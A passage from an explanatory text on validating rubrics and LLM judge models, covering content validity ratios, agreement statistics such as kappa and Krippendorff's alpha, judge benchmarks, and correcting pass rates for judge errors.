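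Training a Llama model on thousands of expert-written rubrics raised its F1 for matching experts' criteria on new prompts from 0.64 to 0.79 (He et al.). But comparing rubrics by their wording can mislead, because two rubrics can rank responses the same way despite different wording, or have similar wording but differ on the one criterion that matters. *Rubricon* (2026) therefore scores the same responses with generated and expert-written rubrics and compares the rankings.

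A judge model's consistency with its own rubric is weak evidence that the rubric is good. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found that language models write understandable criteria and that each model applies its own criteria consistently, but that their scoring is less reliable on tasks that depend on facts.

### Asking a panel what is essential

Test makers face the same problem when they write questions for an exam or a questionnaire. They usually check the coverage, or content validity, of these items by having experts review them, as the teachers did for the adult reading test. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple statistic for this. Each expert labels each item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If nₑ of N experts choose "essential", the content validity ratio is

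CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2).

The ratio is 1 if every expert considers the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do.

Suppose the chatbot's developer shows ten customer-service managers the instruction and three criteria. All ten rate the word limit as essential, so its ratio is (10 − 5)/5 = 1. Eight rate acknowledging the customer's trouble as essential, which gives (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6, and three rate apologizing as essential, which gives (3 − 5)/5 = −0.4.

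Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, calculated the smallest number of votes an item needs so that a panel would reach it no more than 5% of the time if each expert flipped a coin. A panel of five needs all five votes, a panel of ten needs nine, and a panel of 20 needs 15. Ten coin flips give eight or more heads 5.5% of the time, so the criterion about acknowledging the customer's trouble, with eight votes out of ten, just misses the cutoff. A developer who followed the rule strictly would drop it, leaving the rubric with no criterion for warmth.

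In this example, the ratio can't reveal that the list leaves out warmth, because it only evaluates the listed criteria one by one, so a developer also has to ask the panel what is missing. Test makers often collect other ratings too. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, a study of a questionnaire for medical sciences students, had ten experts rate both how essential and how relevant each item was.

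In a later version of their paper, Qi and colleagues applied these ideas to rubrics. They planted known faults in expert-written rubrics and computed 17 measurements of each rubric, including the average content validity ratio from a panel of five. A simple statistical classifier using these measurements identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model that named the fault directly and 12.5% for guessing. The average content validity ratio fell as they made more of a rubric's criteria hackable.

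When Qi and colleagues merged separate criteria into bundled ones, the rubric's average relevance should have fallen, but it rose because each bundled criterion covered more of the task. A developer who selected rubrics for high average relevance would therefore tend to choose bundled criteria.

The classifier's accuracy on real rubrics is less certain. Qi and colleagues planted one type of fault at a time, but the generated rubrics in their earlier study often had three or more types. When they tested whether a rubric's weights matched the importance of its criteria, they also treated any criterion with a ratio above zero as a core requirement. With a panel of five, that takes three votes, which random voting would produce half the time.

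### Bad rubrics and bad scoring

A judge model can apply a bad rubric correctly. In one RubricBench example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the missing information, while a generated rubric checks whether the response calculated a figure correctly. A judge model correctly applied the generated rubric and accepted a response that assumed 3%, but people preferred the rejected response, which asked for the rate. Some users might prefer an estimate, but a more accurate judge model wouldn't resolve that disagreement about what a good response should do.

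A judge model can also misapply a good rubric. In another comparison, the user needed a complete replacement for a piece of game code. The judge model noted that one response didn't provide it, but chose that response anyway because its explanation was better. Even with human-written rubrics, the best judge models in RubricBench chose the wrong response about 15% of the time. Some of these errors are misapplications, while others come from debatable preferences or rubrics that don't separate the two responses.

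Scoring each criterion separately is meant to make the judge model less likely to misapply the criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software package for scoring with rubrics, sends each criterion to the judge model in its own request, so that a good impression on one criterion is less likely to affect the others. In InFoBench, by contrast, the judge model answered the questions in sequence and could see its earlier answers.

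Human labels on each criterion can show that a judge model misapplies a rubric, but not that the rubric itself is bad. People who had to decide whether a response calculated the savings correctly would agree with the judge model. Finding the fault in the rubric requires comparing the criteria with the instruction, or the resulting scores with preferences that people formed without the rubric.

Errors in the rubric and the judge model can also cancel out. Suppose the chatbot's rubric includes the apology that the instruction never requested, and a judge model wrongly counts any sympathetic remark as an apology. A more accurate judge model would apply that criterion correctly, but it would mark down warm replies that followed the instruction without apologizing. The overall score would then be a worse measure of instruction following.

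## Measuring agreement between scorers

A developer can check whether a judge model applies a rubric correctly by having a person score some of the same responses and comparing the two sets of verdicts. Several statistics can summarize this comparison, and the same verdicts may show excellent agreement by one statistic and poor agreement by another.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of verdicts on which two scorers match. Suppose a person and a judge model each decide whether the customer-service chatbot's replies meet 100 criteria, and they match on 84. Whether 84% is good depends on how often they would match by chance. Two scorers who each marked a random half of the criteria as met would match 50% of the time. If each marked a random 90% as met, they would agree on "met" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and on "unmet" 1% of the time, for a total of 82% agreement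 by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each scorer uses each verdict. The table shows three sets of 100 verdicts, all with 84% agreement.

| Person's verdicts | Both "met" | Both "unmet" | Only the judge model "met" | Only the person "met" | Chance agreement | Kappa |
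|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 met, 50 unmet | 42 | 42 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 0.68 |
| 90 met, 10 unmet | 76 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 72% | 0.42 |
| 90 met, 10 unmet | 82 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 82% | 0.11 |

In the top row, kappa is (0.84 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.68. In the bottom row, where both scorers call 90% of the criteria met, it is (0.84 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.11. Part of this drop reflects poorer judging, because the judge model in the bottom row accepts eight of the ten criteria that the person called unmet. The rest occurs because most criteria in the sample are met. In the middle row, the judge model makes errors at about the same rates as in the top row, roughly one in six for both met and unmet criteria, but kappa still falls to 0.42. When nearly all the criteria are met, chance agreement is already close to perfect agreement, so a few errors lower kappa sharply.

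A low kappa can therefore mean a poor judge model, a lopsided sample, or both, and readers can distinguish these causes only if they have the four counts. Lopsided samples are common in instruction following because current systems meet most criteria in an ordinary rubric. Developers can test the judge model better by adding replies that deliberately break the instruction, but the percent agreement then no longer describes ordinary use.

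### Ratings and larger groups of scorers

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa takes the size of the disagreement into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance).

Weighted kappa measures each disagreement by the distance between the two ratings if the weights are linear, or by the square of that distance if they are quadratic. Under quadratic weights, a gap of two points therefore counts four times as much as a gap of one. Both versions equal ordinary kappa on yes-or-no criteria.

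In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) studied ways to make a language model write about a chosen concept. A judge model rated responses 0, 1 or 2 for fluency and for presence of the concept, and the researchers checked it by rating about 1,200 responses themselves. Their ratings matched the judge model's 85% of the time for fluency and 84% of the time for the concept, but linearly weighted kappa was 0.620 for fluency and 0.779 for the concept. The fluency ratings must have been more bunched together, so that chance alone would have produced smaller disagreements.

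Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa, one minus observed over expected disagreement, but works for any number of scorers and with missing verdicts. The user chooses how to weight disagreements, counting all mismatches equally for categories and larger gaps more heavily for ordered or numerical ratings. Alpha estimates chance agreement from all scorers' verdicts pooled together, whereas kappa uses how often each scorer gives each verdict. If one scorer is more lenient than the other, alpha will usually be a little lower than kappa.

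For numerical ratings there is also the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses:

intraclass correlation = V(responses) / [V(responses) + V(scorers) + V(noise)].

V(scorers) is the variation in scores that comes from some scorers being more generous than others. If a judge model rated every reply one point higher than a person did, its ratings would correlate perfectly with the person's but never match them. The formula above includes V(scorers), so such a shift lowers the result. This is appropriate if the developer will publish the average score or set a pass mark. A "consistency" version of the statistic leaves V(scorers) out, which is enough if one judge model rates both versions of the chatbot and only the difference between their scores matters.

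| Statistic | Use it for | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A plain description of any verdicts | Depends on the number of categories and how common each is |
| Cohen's kappa | Two scorers, unordered verdicts | Falls when one verdict dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two scorers, ordered ratings | Changes with the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of scorers, any scale, missing verdicts | Changes with the measure of distance |
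| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings from several scorers or repeated runs | Falls when the responses are similar in quality |

### Twenty-one judge models and a puzzling gap

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the largest comparison of this kind, in which 21 judge models made about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labeled with people's preferences or a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

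On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. For every judge model, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than the exact-match rate. Norman and colleagues called this gap "kappa deflation" and attributed it to chance agreement, which exact matching does not correct for.

Chance agreement explains only about half of the gap between the exact-match figure of 84.9% and the kappa of 0.511. The exact-match figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues don't state whether kappa excludes them too, but the numbers imply that it includes them. If kappa were based on 84.9% agreement, it would be 0.77 with chance agreement at one third, the value they assume, and 0.70 with chance agreement at one half. Working backward from 0.511 with chance agreement at one third gives an observed agreement of about 67%.

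That estimate fits an earlier result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without them. So of the 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 18 come from including ties and 16 from correcting for chance. Including ties lowers agreement because judge models seldom declare them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25% of single-question comparisons and had particular trouble recognizing the ties that people called.

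Norman and colleagues also argue that the gap is largest on MT-Bench because balanced labels raise chance agreement. This is backward. When two scorers use the verdicts equally often, balance makes chance agreement as low as it can be, as in the top row of the table of 100 verdicts. Three balanced categories bring it down further, to one third. If both statistics came from the same comparisons, the gap would be

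pₒ − κ = (1 − pₒ) × pₑ / (1 − pₑ),

which for 84.9% agreement and three balanced categories is 7.5 points. They call RewardBench's labels imbalanced, but they had randomized which response came first, and this balanced the labels. The gap there averages only about 10 points mainly because the judge models seldom disagreed with the labels. Without the randomization, the preferred response always came first, and kappa was 0 for every judge model, however good, since one of the two scorers never varied.

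Reporting kappa is still sound advice, provided that kappa and raw agreement describe the same items. A judge's kappa on one benchmark also reveals little about its kappa on another. Kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench kappas are too close for the ranks to mean much, but someone who chose Llama for its agreement with people's preferences would still have had one of the weakest judges of correctness. Neither benchmark measures how well it recognizes a warm reply.

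### Agreement with oneself

A judge model's agreement with people is separate from its test-retest reliability, its agreement with itself when it scores the same responses again. Norman and colleagues measured test-retest reliability by repeating each judgment three to five times. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly (alpha of 0.979), but its kappa with the correct labels was 0.289. It also changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the responses.

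Two other studies found much lower self-agreement. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench and on SummaC, where the judge model decides whether a summary is factually consistent with an article. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same MT-Bench verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times and reported the flip rate, the share of runs that differed from the most common verdict.

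| Study | Task | Temperature | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench | 0 | Alpha | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | MT-Bench | 0.6 | Alpha | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | SummaC | 0.6 | Alpha | 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Yagubyan | 29 close pairs | 1.0 | Flip rate | 13.6% on average |
| Yagubyan | 29 close pairs | 0 | Flip rate | 2.8% and 7.9% |

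Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, probably accounts for much of the difference. Yagubyan's judge models were far more consistent at temperature 0, but not perfectly so, since the hardware and software that run a model can introduce small variations. The studies also used different judge models, and Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the written reasoning that some models produce before a verdict.

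The tasks weren't equally hard. Yagubyan chose pairs of responses that were similar in quality, and about half of the pairs accounted for most of the flips. The order of the responses also varied at random between runs, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position rather than random noise.

The statistics are also on different scales. If a judge model departed from its usual verdict in 13.6% of runs on every pair, any two runs would agree about 76% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.53 when the two verdicts are equally common. One paper could therefore report this behavior as 86% consistency, and another as a kappa that most readers would call mediocre.

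Yagubyan's judge models also rated each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, and the intraclass correlations were 0.58 and 0.77. These correlations are low partly because the responses were very similar, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts more repeatable but not more correct. On SummaC, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning off random sampling left accuracy 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average for a single random run, which is within the normal spread between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three random runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Voting can remove only errors that vary from run to run, not mistakes that the judge model makes every time. Yagubyan estimated that it takes 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, but that verdict may itself be wrong.

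### When people disagree

People also disagree with each other, so 100% agreement is rarely a realistic target. For the first question in each MT-Bench conversation, Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other 63% of the time when ties were included and 81% when they were excluded. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often, at 66% and 85%. Researchers often call agreement between people the human ceiling and conclude that a judge model that reaches it is as good as a person.

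A judge model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between people isn't a strict ceiling. Suppose each response has a correct pass/fail verdict, and each person independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. Two people will then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a perfect judge model will agree with each of them 90% of the time. A judge model that agrees with each person 85% of the time exceeds the agreement between people but still makes errors. To detect those errors, the developer has to compare its verdicts with the majority verdict of several people, whose individual mistakes mostly cancel out.

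Agreement also depends on which responses are scored. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for systems of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The rate at which people agree with each other is therefore a fair ceiling for an automated scorer only if it was measured on the same responses.

Scorers sometimes disagree about what an instruction means. In Macocco and colleagues' study, weighted kappa for instruction following was 0.456, well below the other measures. In 176 cases, the judge model gave a response the top rating of 2 and a person gave it 1. In a typical case, the prompt was "Explain a belief" and the response defined the word "belief" as a deep personal conviction. The judge model rated this as following the instruction, but the human raters thought the response had merely elaborated on the prompt. Without these cases, one-point differences would have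 been about as common for instruction following as for fluency or the concept.

This may not be judge error, because the prompt leaves unclear whether a definition is enough. On 30 shared examples, the human raters had an average weighted kappa of 0.82 with each other across all the measures, so they seem to have shared a standard. But they also wrote the study, and may have had a common understanding that the written instructions didn't convey to the judge model. Better labels wouldn't settle this, because someone still has to decide what "explain a belief" requires and put that in the judge instruction.

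Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied items for which a single rater may consider more than one rating correct. They argue that forcing raters to choose one makes the comparison with a judge model misleading. Suppose 70 of the chatbot's 100 replies clearly do or don't acknowledge the customer's trouble, while the other 30, such as "Let's get you back online", could reasonably get either verdict. If people rate all 30 as met and the judge model rates them as unmet, agreement will be 70%, even though both would have selected both verdicts for those replies if allowed. A cruder judge model that failed to detect the ambiguity but happened to favor "met" could reach 100%.

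Guerdan and colleagues ask raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. They prove that nobody can reconstruct these answers from forced choices unless the options cover every case, for example with a "maybe" that raters must choose when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. The choice of method can change which judge model looks best. In a test on toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first by agreement with the full sets of verdicts but second to last by forced choice. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, selecting a judge model by forced choice led to results up to 31% worse than selecting it by their method, assuming that the full set of reasonable verdicts is the right standard.

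The chatbot's developer could first rewrite the criterion to remove as much ambiguity as possible, then have people mark the replies that could still be judged either way. How to count those replies depends on what the scores are for. A company that has promised its customers sympathy might count them as failing the criterion, while a developer looking for gross failures might count them as passing.

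### How much agreement is enough

Essay scoring has the best-known standards for accepting an automated scorer. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, recommended that an automated score meet the following thresholds before a testing program uses it:

- Its quadratic weighted kappa and its correlation with human scores should both be at least 0.70.
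- Its agreement with a person should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two people.
- Its average should differ from the human average by no more than 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.10 within any subgroup of test takers.

The threshold is 0.70 because a correlation that high accounts for about half the variation in human scores (0.70² = 0.49), roughly the point at which signal outweighs noise. The limit on the drop from human agreement prevents a much worse program from replacing a second human rater. The limit on the difference between average scores catches a program that ranks essays well but scores them too high, which correlation can't detect.

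These rules can conflict when people disagree with each other. On MT-Bench with ties included, people agree 63% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511 is no worse, so it would pass the comparison with people but fail the threshold of 0.70. This is only a rough application of the rules, because the two kappas were calculated differently and the thresholds were meant for essay scales. Still, the judge model may be as good as one more human rater, but one human rater is too unreliable to support a claim about a single response.

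The cutoff of 0.70 is a convention, and other fields use different ones. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat 0.8 as the accepted level for alpha. Lopsided samples lower all these coefficients, so a good judge model can fall below a fixed cutoff merely because the chatbot rarely fails.

### Good overall agreement and poor choices

A judge model can agree fairly well with reference scores and still be poor at the task a developer needs it for. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many teams would consider usable. But choosing the top-rated response for each prompt gave only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time,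 compared with 25% for random guessing.

The overall correlation was higher mostly because some prompts lead to better responses than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's ratings and 81% in the reference scores. Agreeing that answers to one prompt are generally better than answers to another doesn't help anyone choose between four answers to the same prompt. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

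GPT-5 also gave both responses the same rating in 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, whereas the reference scores tied in only 16%. In Landesberg's illustration, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge model gives all four the same top rating, the choice among them is random, with an expected quality of 0.74, even though the judge's ratings can still correlate well across prompts. The reference scores came with the dataset rather than from new human votes, so errors in them may explain some of the weak correlation within prompts.

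Landesberg suggests that overall correlation may still be adequate for ranking systems over many prompts. Averaging reduces random errors, but differences between prompts cancel out when both versions of the chatbot answer the same 40 test prompts. A judge model's ratings could correlate with human ratings mainly because both are lower for angry customers, who get worse replies than polite ones, even if the judge model cannot distinguish the new version from the old. To check for this, the developer can subtract the old reply's rating from the new reply's for each prompt, once with the judge model's ratings and once with a person's, and see whether the two sets of differences agree.

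## How often judge models are right about a single criterion

A checklist score adds up many yes-or-no verdicts, so a developer can rely on it only if the judge model gets most of them right. In 2026, three research groups published benchmarks that compare judge models' verdicts on single criteria with reference labels. The best judge models were clearly worse than people on one benchmark and about as good on another. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers chose the criteria and produced the labels.

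### Labels from a panel of models

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked, from benchmarks including InFoBench and AdvancedIF. Nine open models answered the instructions. Other models then produced the labels in three stages:

1. Four judge models (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) scored each response on its whole checklist at once. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
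2. The same four scored each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label. These 2,034 verdicts form the easy set.
3. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons and decided. If both gave the same verdict, it became the label. These 1,452 verdicts form the hard set, and the researchers dropped the others.

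Two people then labeled a random sample of 160 of the 3,486 verdicts and settled their differences by discussion. Their agreed labels matched the models' 85.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. About one in seven of the models' labels may therefore be wrong, though with a sample of this size the true figure could be between one in ten and one in five.

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks use as their judge model, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%.

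The 56.0% figure is a poor guide to GPT-4o's accuracy in ordinary use, because the hard set contains only criteria on which four judge models disagreed twice. When four judges split on a yes-or-no question, between one and three of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on such questions must be between 25% and 75%, however accurate they are on other questions. On a separate set of human-labeled verdicts, the same four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, and the benchmark leaves out most criteria on which they all agree.

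The top score on the hard set is 84.8%, from o3, which was also used to make the labels. Any mistake that o3 shared with DeepSeek-R1 became a label, so o3 is marked right for repeating it and a judge model that avoids it is marked wrong. The effect may not be large, since DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage and scored only 73.6%. Still, Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is more convincing because that model was not used for labeling.

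### Why judge models miss violations

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) relied on people instead. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Two annotators judged each response against every constraint that a program could not check, and an inspector checked samples and resolved disagreements. A new group then repeated the process to provide a human baseline, so "people" in the table refers to a small team with an inspector, not one person.

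| Scorer | F1 for met constraints | F1 for unmet constraints | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

F1 for unmet constraints is high only if the scorer finds most violations and raises few false alarms. The ranking column gives a correlation that equals 1 if the scorer puts every pair of responses in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. Wen and colleagues ranked one response above another only if the first met every constraint the second met and at least one more.

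All of the scorers did worse on unmet constraints than on met ones, and the weaker judge models did much worse. This is partly because the responses met 74.6% of the constraints. A scorer that marked every constraint as met would get an F1 of about 0.85 for met constraints and 0 for unmet ones, and Qwen2.5 72B's scores are not far from that. Even a scorer that was wrong on 10% of each kind would have a lower F1 for unmet constraints (0.82) than for met ones (0.93). Out of 1,000 constraints, it would correctly flag 229 of the 254 unmet ones but also flag 75 of the 746 met ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

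Gemini 3 Pro's gap is wider than that, so it must also be lenient. If its two F1 scores came from one pool of verdicts, they would imply that it accepts about 40% of unmet constraints and rejects about 5% of met ones. The same calculation for people gives about a third and 5%. These estimates are rough because Wen and colleagues averaged F1 over instructions, but both Gemini 3 Pro and people clearly err towards leniency. This is probably because a scorer has to notice a violation to report it, and a scorer who overlooks one will mark the constraint as met.

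Missed violations also explain the poor ranking. If one response breaks a constraint that another obeys and the judge model misses the violation, the two responses tie. This problem may grow as systems improve, because judge models ranked responses from stronger systems less accurately. They also had more trouble with constraints on style than on numbers or format.

### Long outputs and newer judge models

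An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web or editing files, and leaves a record much longer than a chatbot's reply. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judge models on such records. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 1,615 human-labeled verdicts on research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and 843 on coding sessions averaging about 49,400 tokens.

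On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for people. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people 90.5%. The best judge models were about as accurate as people, on much longer material than IF-RewardBench contains. These models were newer, but the criteria were also clearer, because Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of them for being subjective, bundling several requirements or depending on missing information.

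In one example, an agent's hidden instructions forbid it from revealing secret keys or mentioning this rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses, citing the rule. The criterion is whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. The judge model answers yes because the agent refused to reveal the key, but the correct answer is no.

Peng and colleagues found two common errors in the verdicts. Judge models accepted partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion, or they added demands that the criterion didn't contain. Which error was more common depended on both the model and the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions but lenient on research reports, so a developer can't assume that error rates measured on one task apply to another.

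Newer models don't always judge single criteria well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three recent lower-priced models on two sets of human-labeled yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were right 76% to 79% of the time about students' chemistry answers and 70% to 80% about chatbots' replies to health questions. Neither set tests instruction following, and both require specialist knowledge.

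The judge models also tended to make the same mistakes. One of them, Jev, returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors Jev made with the most confidence and found that the other judge models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote among these models would not correct most of these errors.

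In Peng and colleagues' results on research reports, the errors of three leading judge models also seem to have been more alike than chance would produce, although they overlapped by only 16%. These judges were wrong less than 10% of the time, so if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent errors would overlap by only about 4%. A second judge model would still have caught many of the errors.

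### One criterion at a time or all together

A judge model can score the whole checklist in one request or each criterion in its own request. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample of their benchmark, with the judge model giving reasons in both cases. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it scored the criteria separately and 70.4% when it scored them together. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%.

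The benchmark's design probably exaggerates these gains. It includes only criteria on which four judge models disagreed when scoring whole checklists, so it overrepresents cases where that method goes wrong. GPT-4.1 was also one of the four, and it helped produce the labels in the easy set by scoring criteria separately. Qwen2.5 32B had no part in the labeling, so its gain of 7.5 points is better evidence.

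People labeled all of RuVerBench's criteria, so it doesn't have these problems. On coding sessions, every judge model that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate when a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. Judging each criterion in a separate request therefore seems to matter most when the evidence is long and scattered, and may not be necessary for a 60-word chatbot reply with four criteria.

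The way judge models are asked to score responses can also change a published score. Pan and colleagues had three judge models score the same set of responses. When the judges scored whole checklists without giving reasons, the share of criteria they marked as met ranged from 55% for GPT-5.1 to 80% for GPT-4o. When they scored each criterion in a separate request and gave reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

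Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, studied much longer lists. They gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave. Each judge scored every rule twice, once by itself and once as part of the full list. The rate of reported violations changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost all of these changes were toward leniency.

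In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when given all 57. Some of the largest shifts were for style rules, including "Be warm" and "Be concise and conversational", which resemble the customer-service chatbot's instruction.

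Liao and colleagues also measured how often a judge model's overall verdict on a set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the individual rules. A set counts as violated if any rule in it is violated. The contradiction rate rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57 rules.

Some of that rise would occur even if the full list had no effect on how the judge model read each rule. If each separate verdict had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 57 verdicts would include at least one false report 44% of the time. The study has no correct labels, so it can't show whether the separate verdicts are too strict or the joint ones too lenient. This accumulation of errors doesn't affect the shift toward leniency on individual rules, and the results from RubricEval and RuVerBench suggest that at least some of that shift is error.

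Asking judge models for a verdict on every rule before their overall verdict significantly reduced contradictions for three of the six models but increased them for two. Training Gemma 4 31B to agree with its separate verdicts lowered its contradiction rate from 71% to 38%, though a judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. The two best rewrites of the rules, which stated priorities and exceptions, removed the contradiction in about 20% of conversations and introduced one in 4%.

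### How errors add up

If a judge model is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten verdicts on a ten-criterion checklist right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Nearly all the accuracies above are lower than 95%.

The effect of judge errors on the score depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. If the score is the share of criteria met, a fully compliant response gets 95% on average. If a response has to meet every criterion to pass, as in AdvancedIF, a fully compliant response passes only 60% of the time.

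The type of error matters as much as the number of errors. The lenient judge model in Zhu's study, for example, accepted 10.4% of unmet criteria and rejected 0.1% of met ones. At those rates, if a response has ten criteria, it passes 99% of the time when it meets them all and about 10% of the time when it breaks exactly one. The pass rate would be too high mainly because the judge passes some responses with a single violation.

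Real errors also cluster. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. When errors cluster within a response, more checklists are entirely correct, but the rest contain several mistakes. Errors that cluster on a criterion distort the chatbot's score more, because the same few criteria apply to all 40 replies. If the judge model scores one of them wrongly every time, adding test prompts won't average out the error.

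### Correcting a pass rate

A developer who knows the judge model's error rates can correct the overall share of criteria met without knowing which verdicts are wrong. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend making this correction with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Let t be the true share of criteria met, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The judge model says "met" for a share 1 − r of the criteria that are met and a share a of those that aren't. The share it reports as met, p, is therefore

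p = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a.

Solving for t gives

t = (p − a) / (1 − a − r).

With Zhu's error rates and an observed share of 80%, the corrected share is (0.80 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104 − 0.001) = 0.778, or about 78%. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 criteria.

| | Judge model says "met" | Judge model says "unmet" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly met | 777 | 1 | 778 |
| Truly unmet | 23 | 199 | 222 |
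| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The correction is small because there are few unmet criteria for the judge model to wrongly accept. It would be larger at a lower observed rate, where 40% would fall to 33%. A judge model can also make a good system look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge model that wrongly accepts 30% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 10% of met ones. This judge model overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it.

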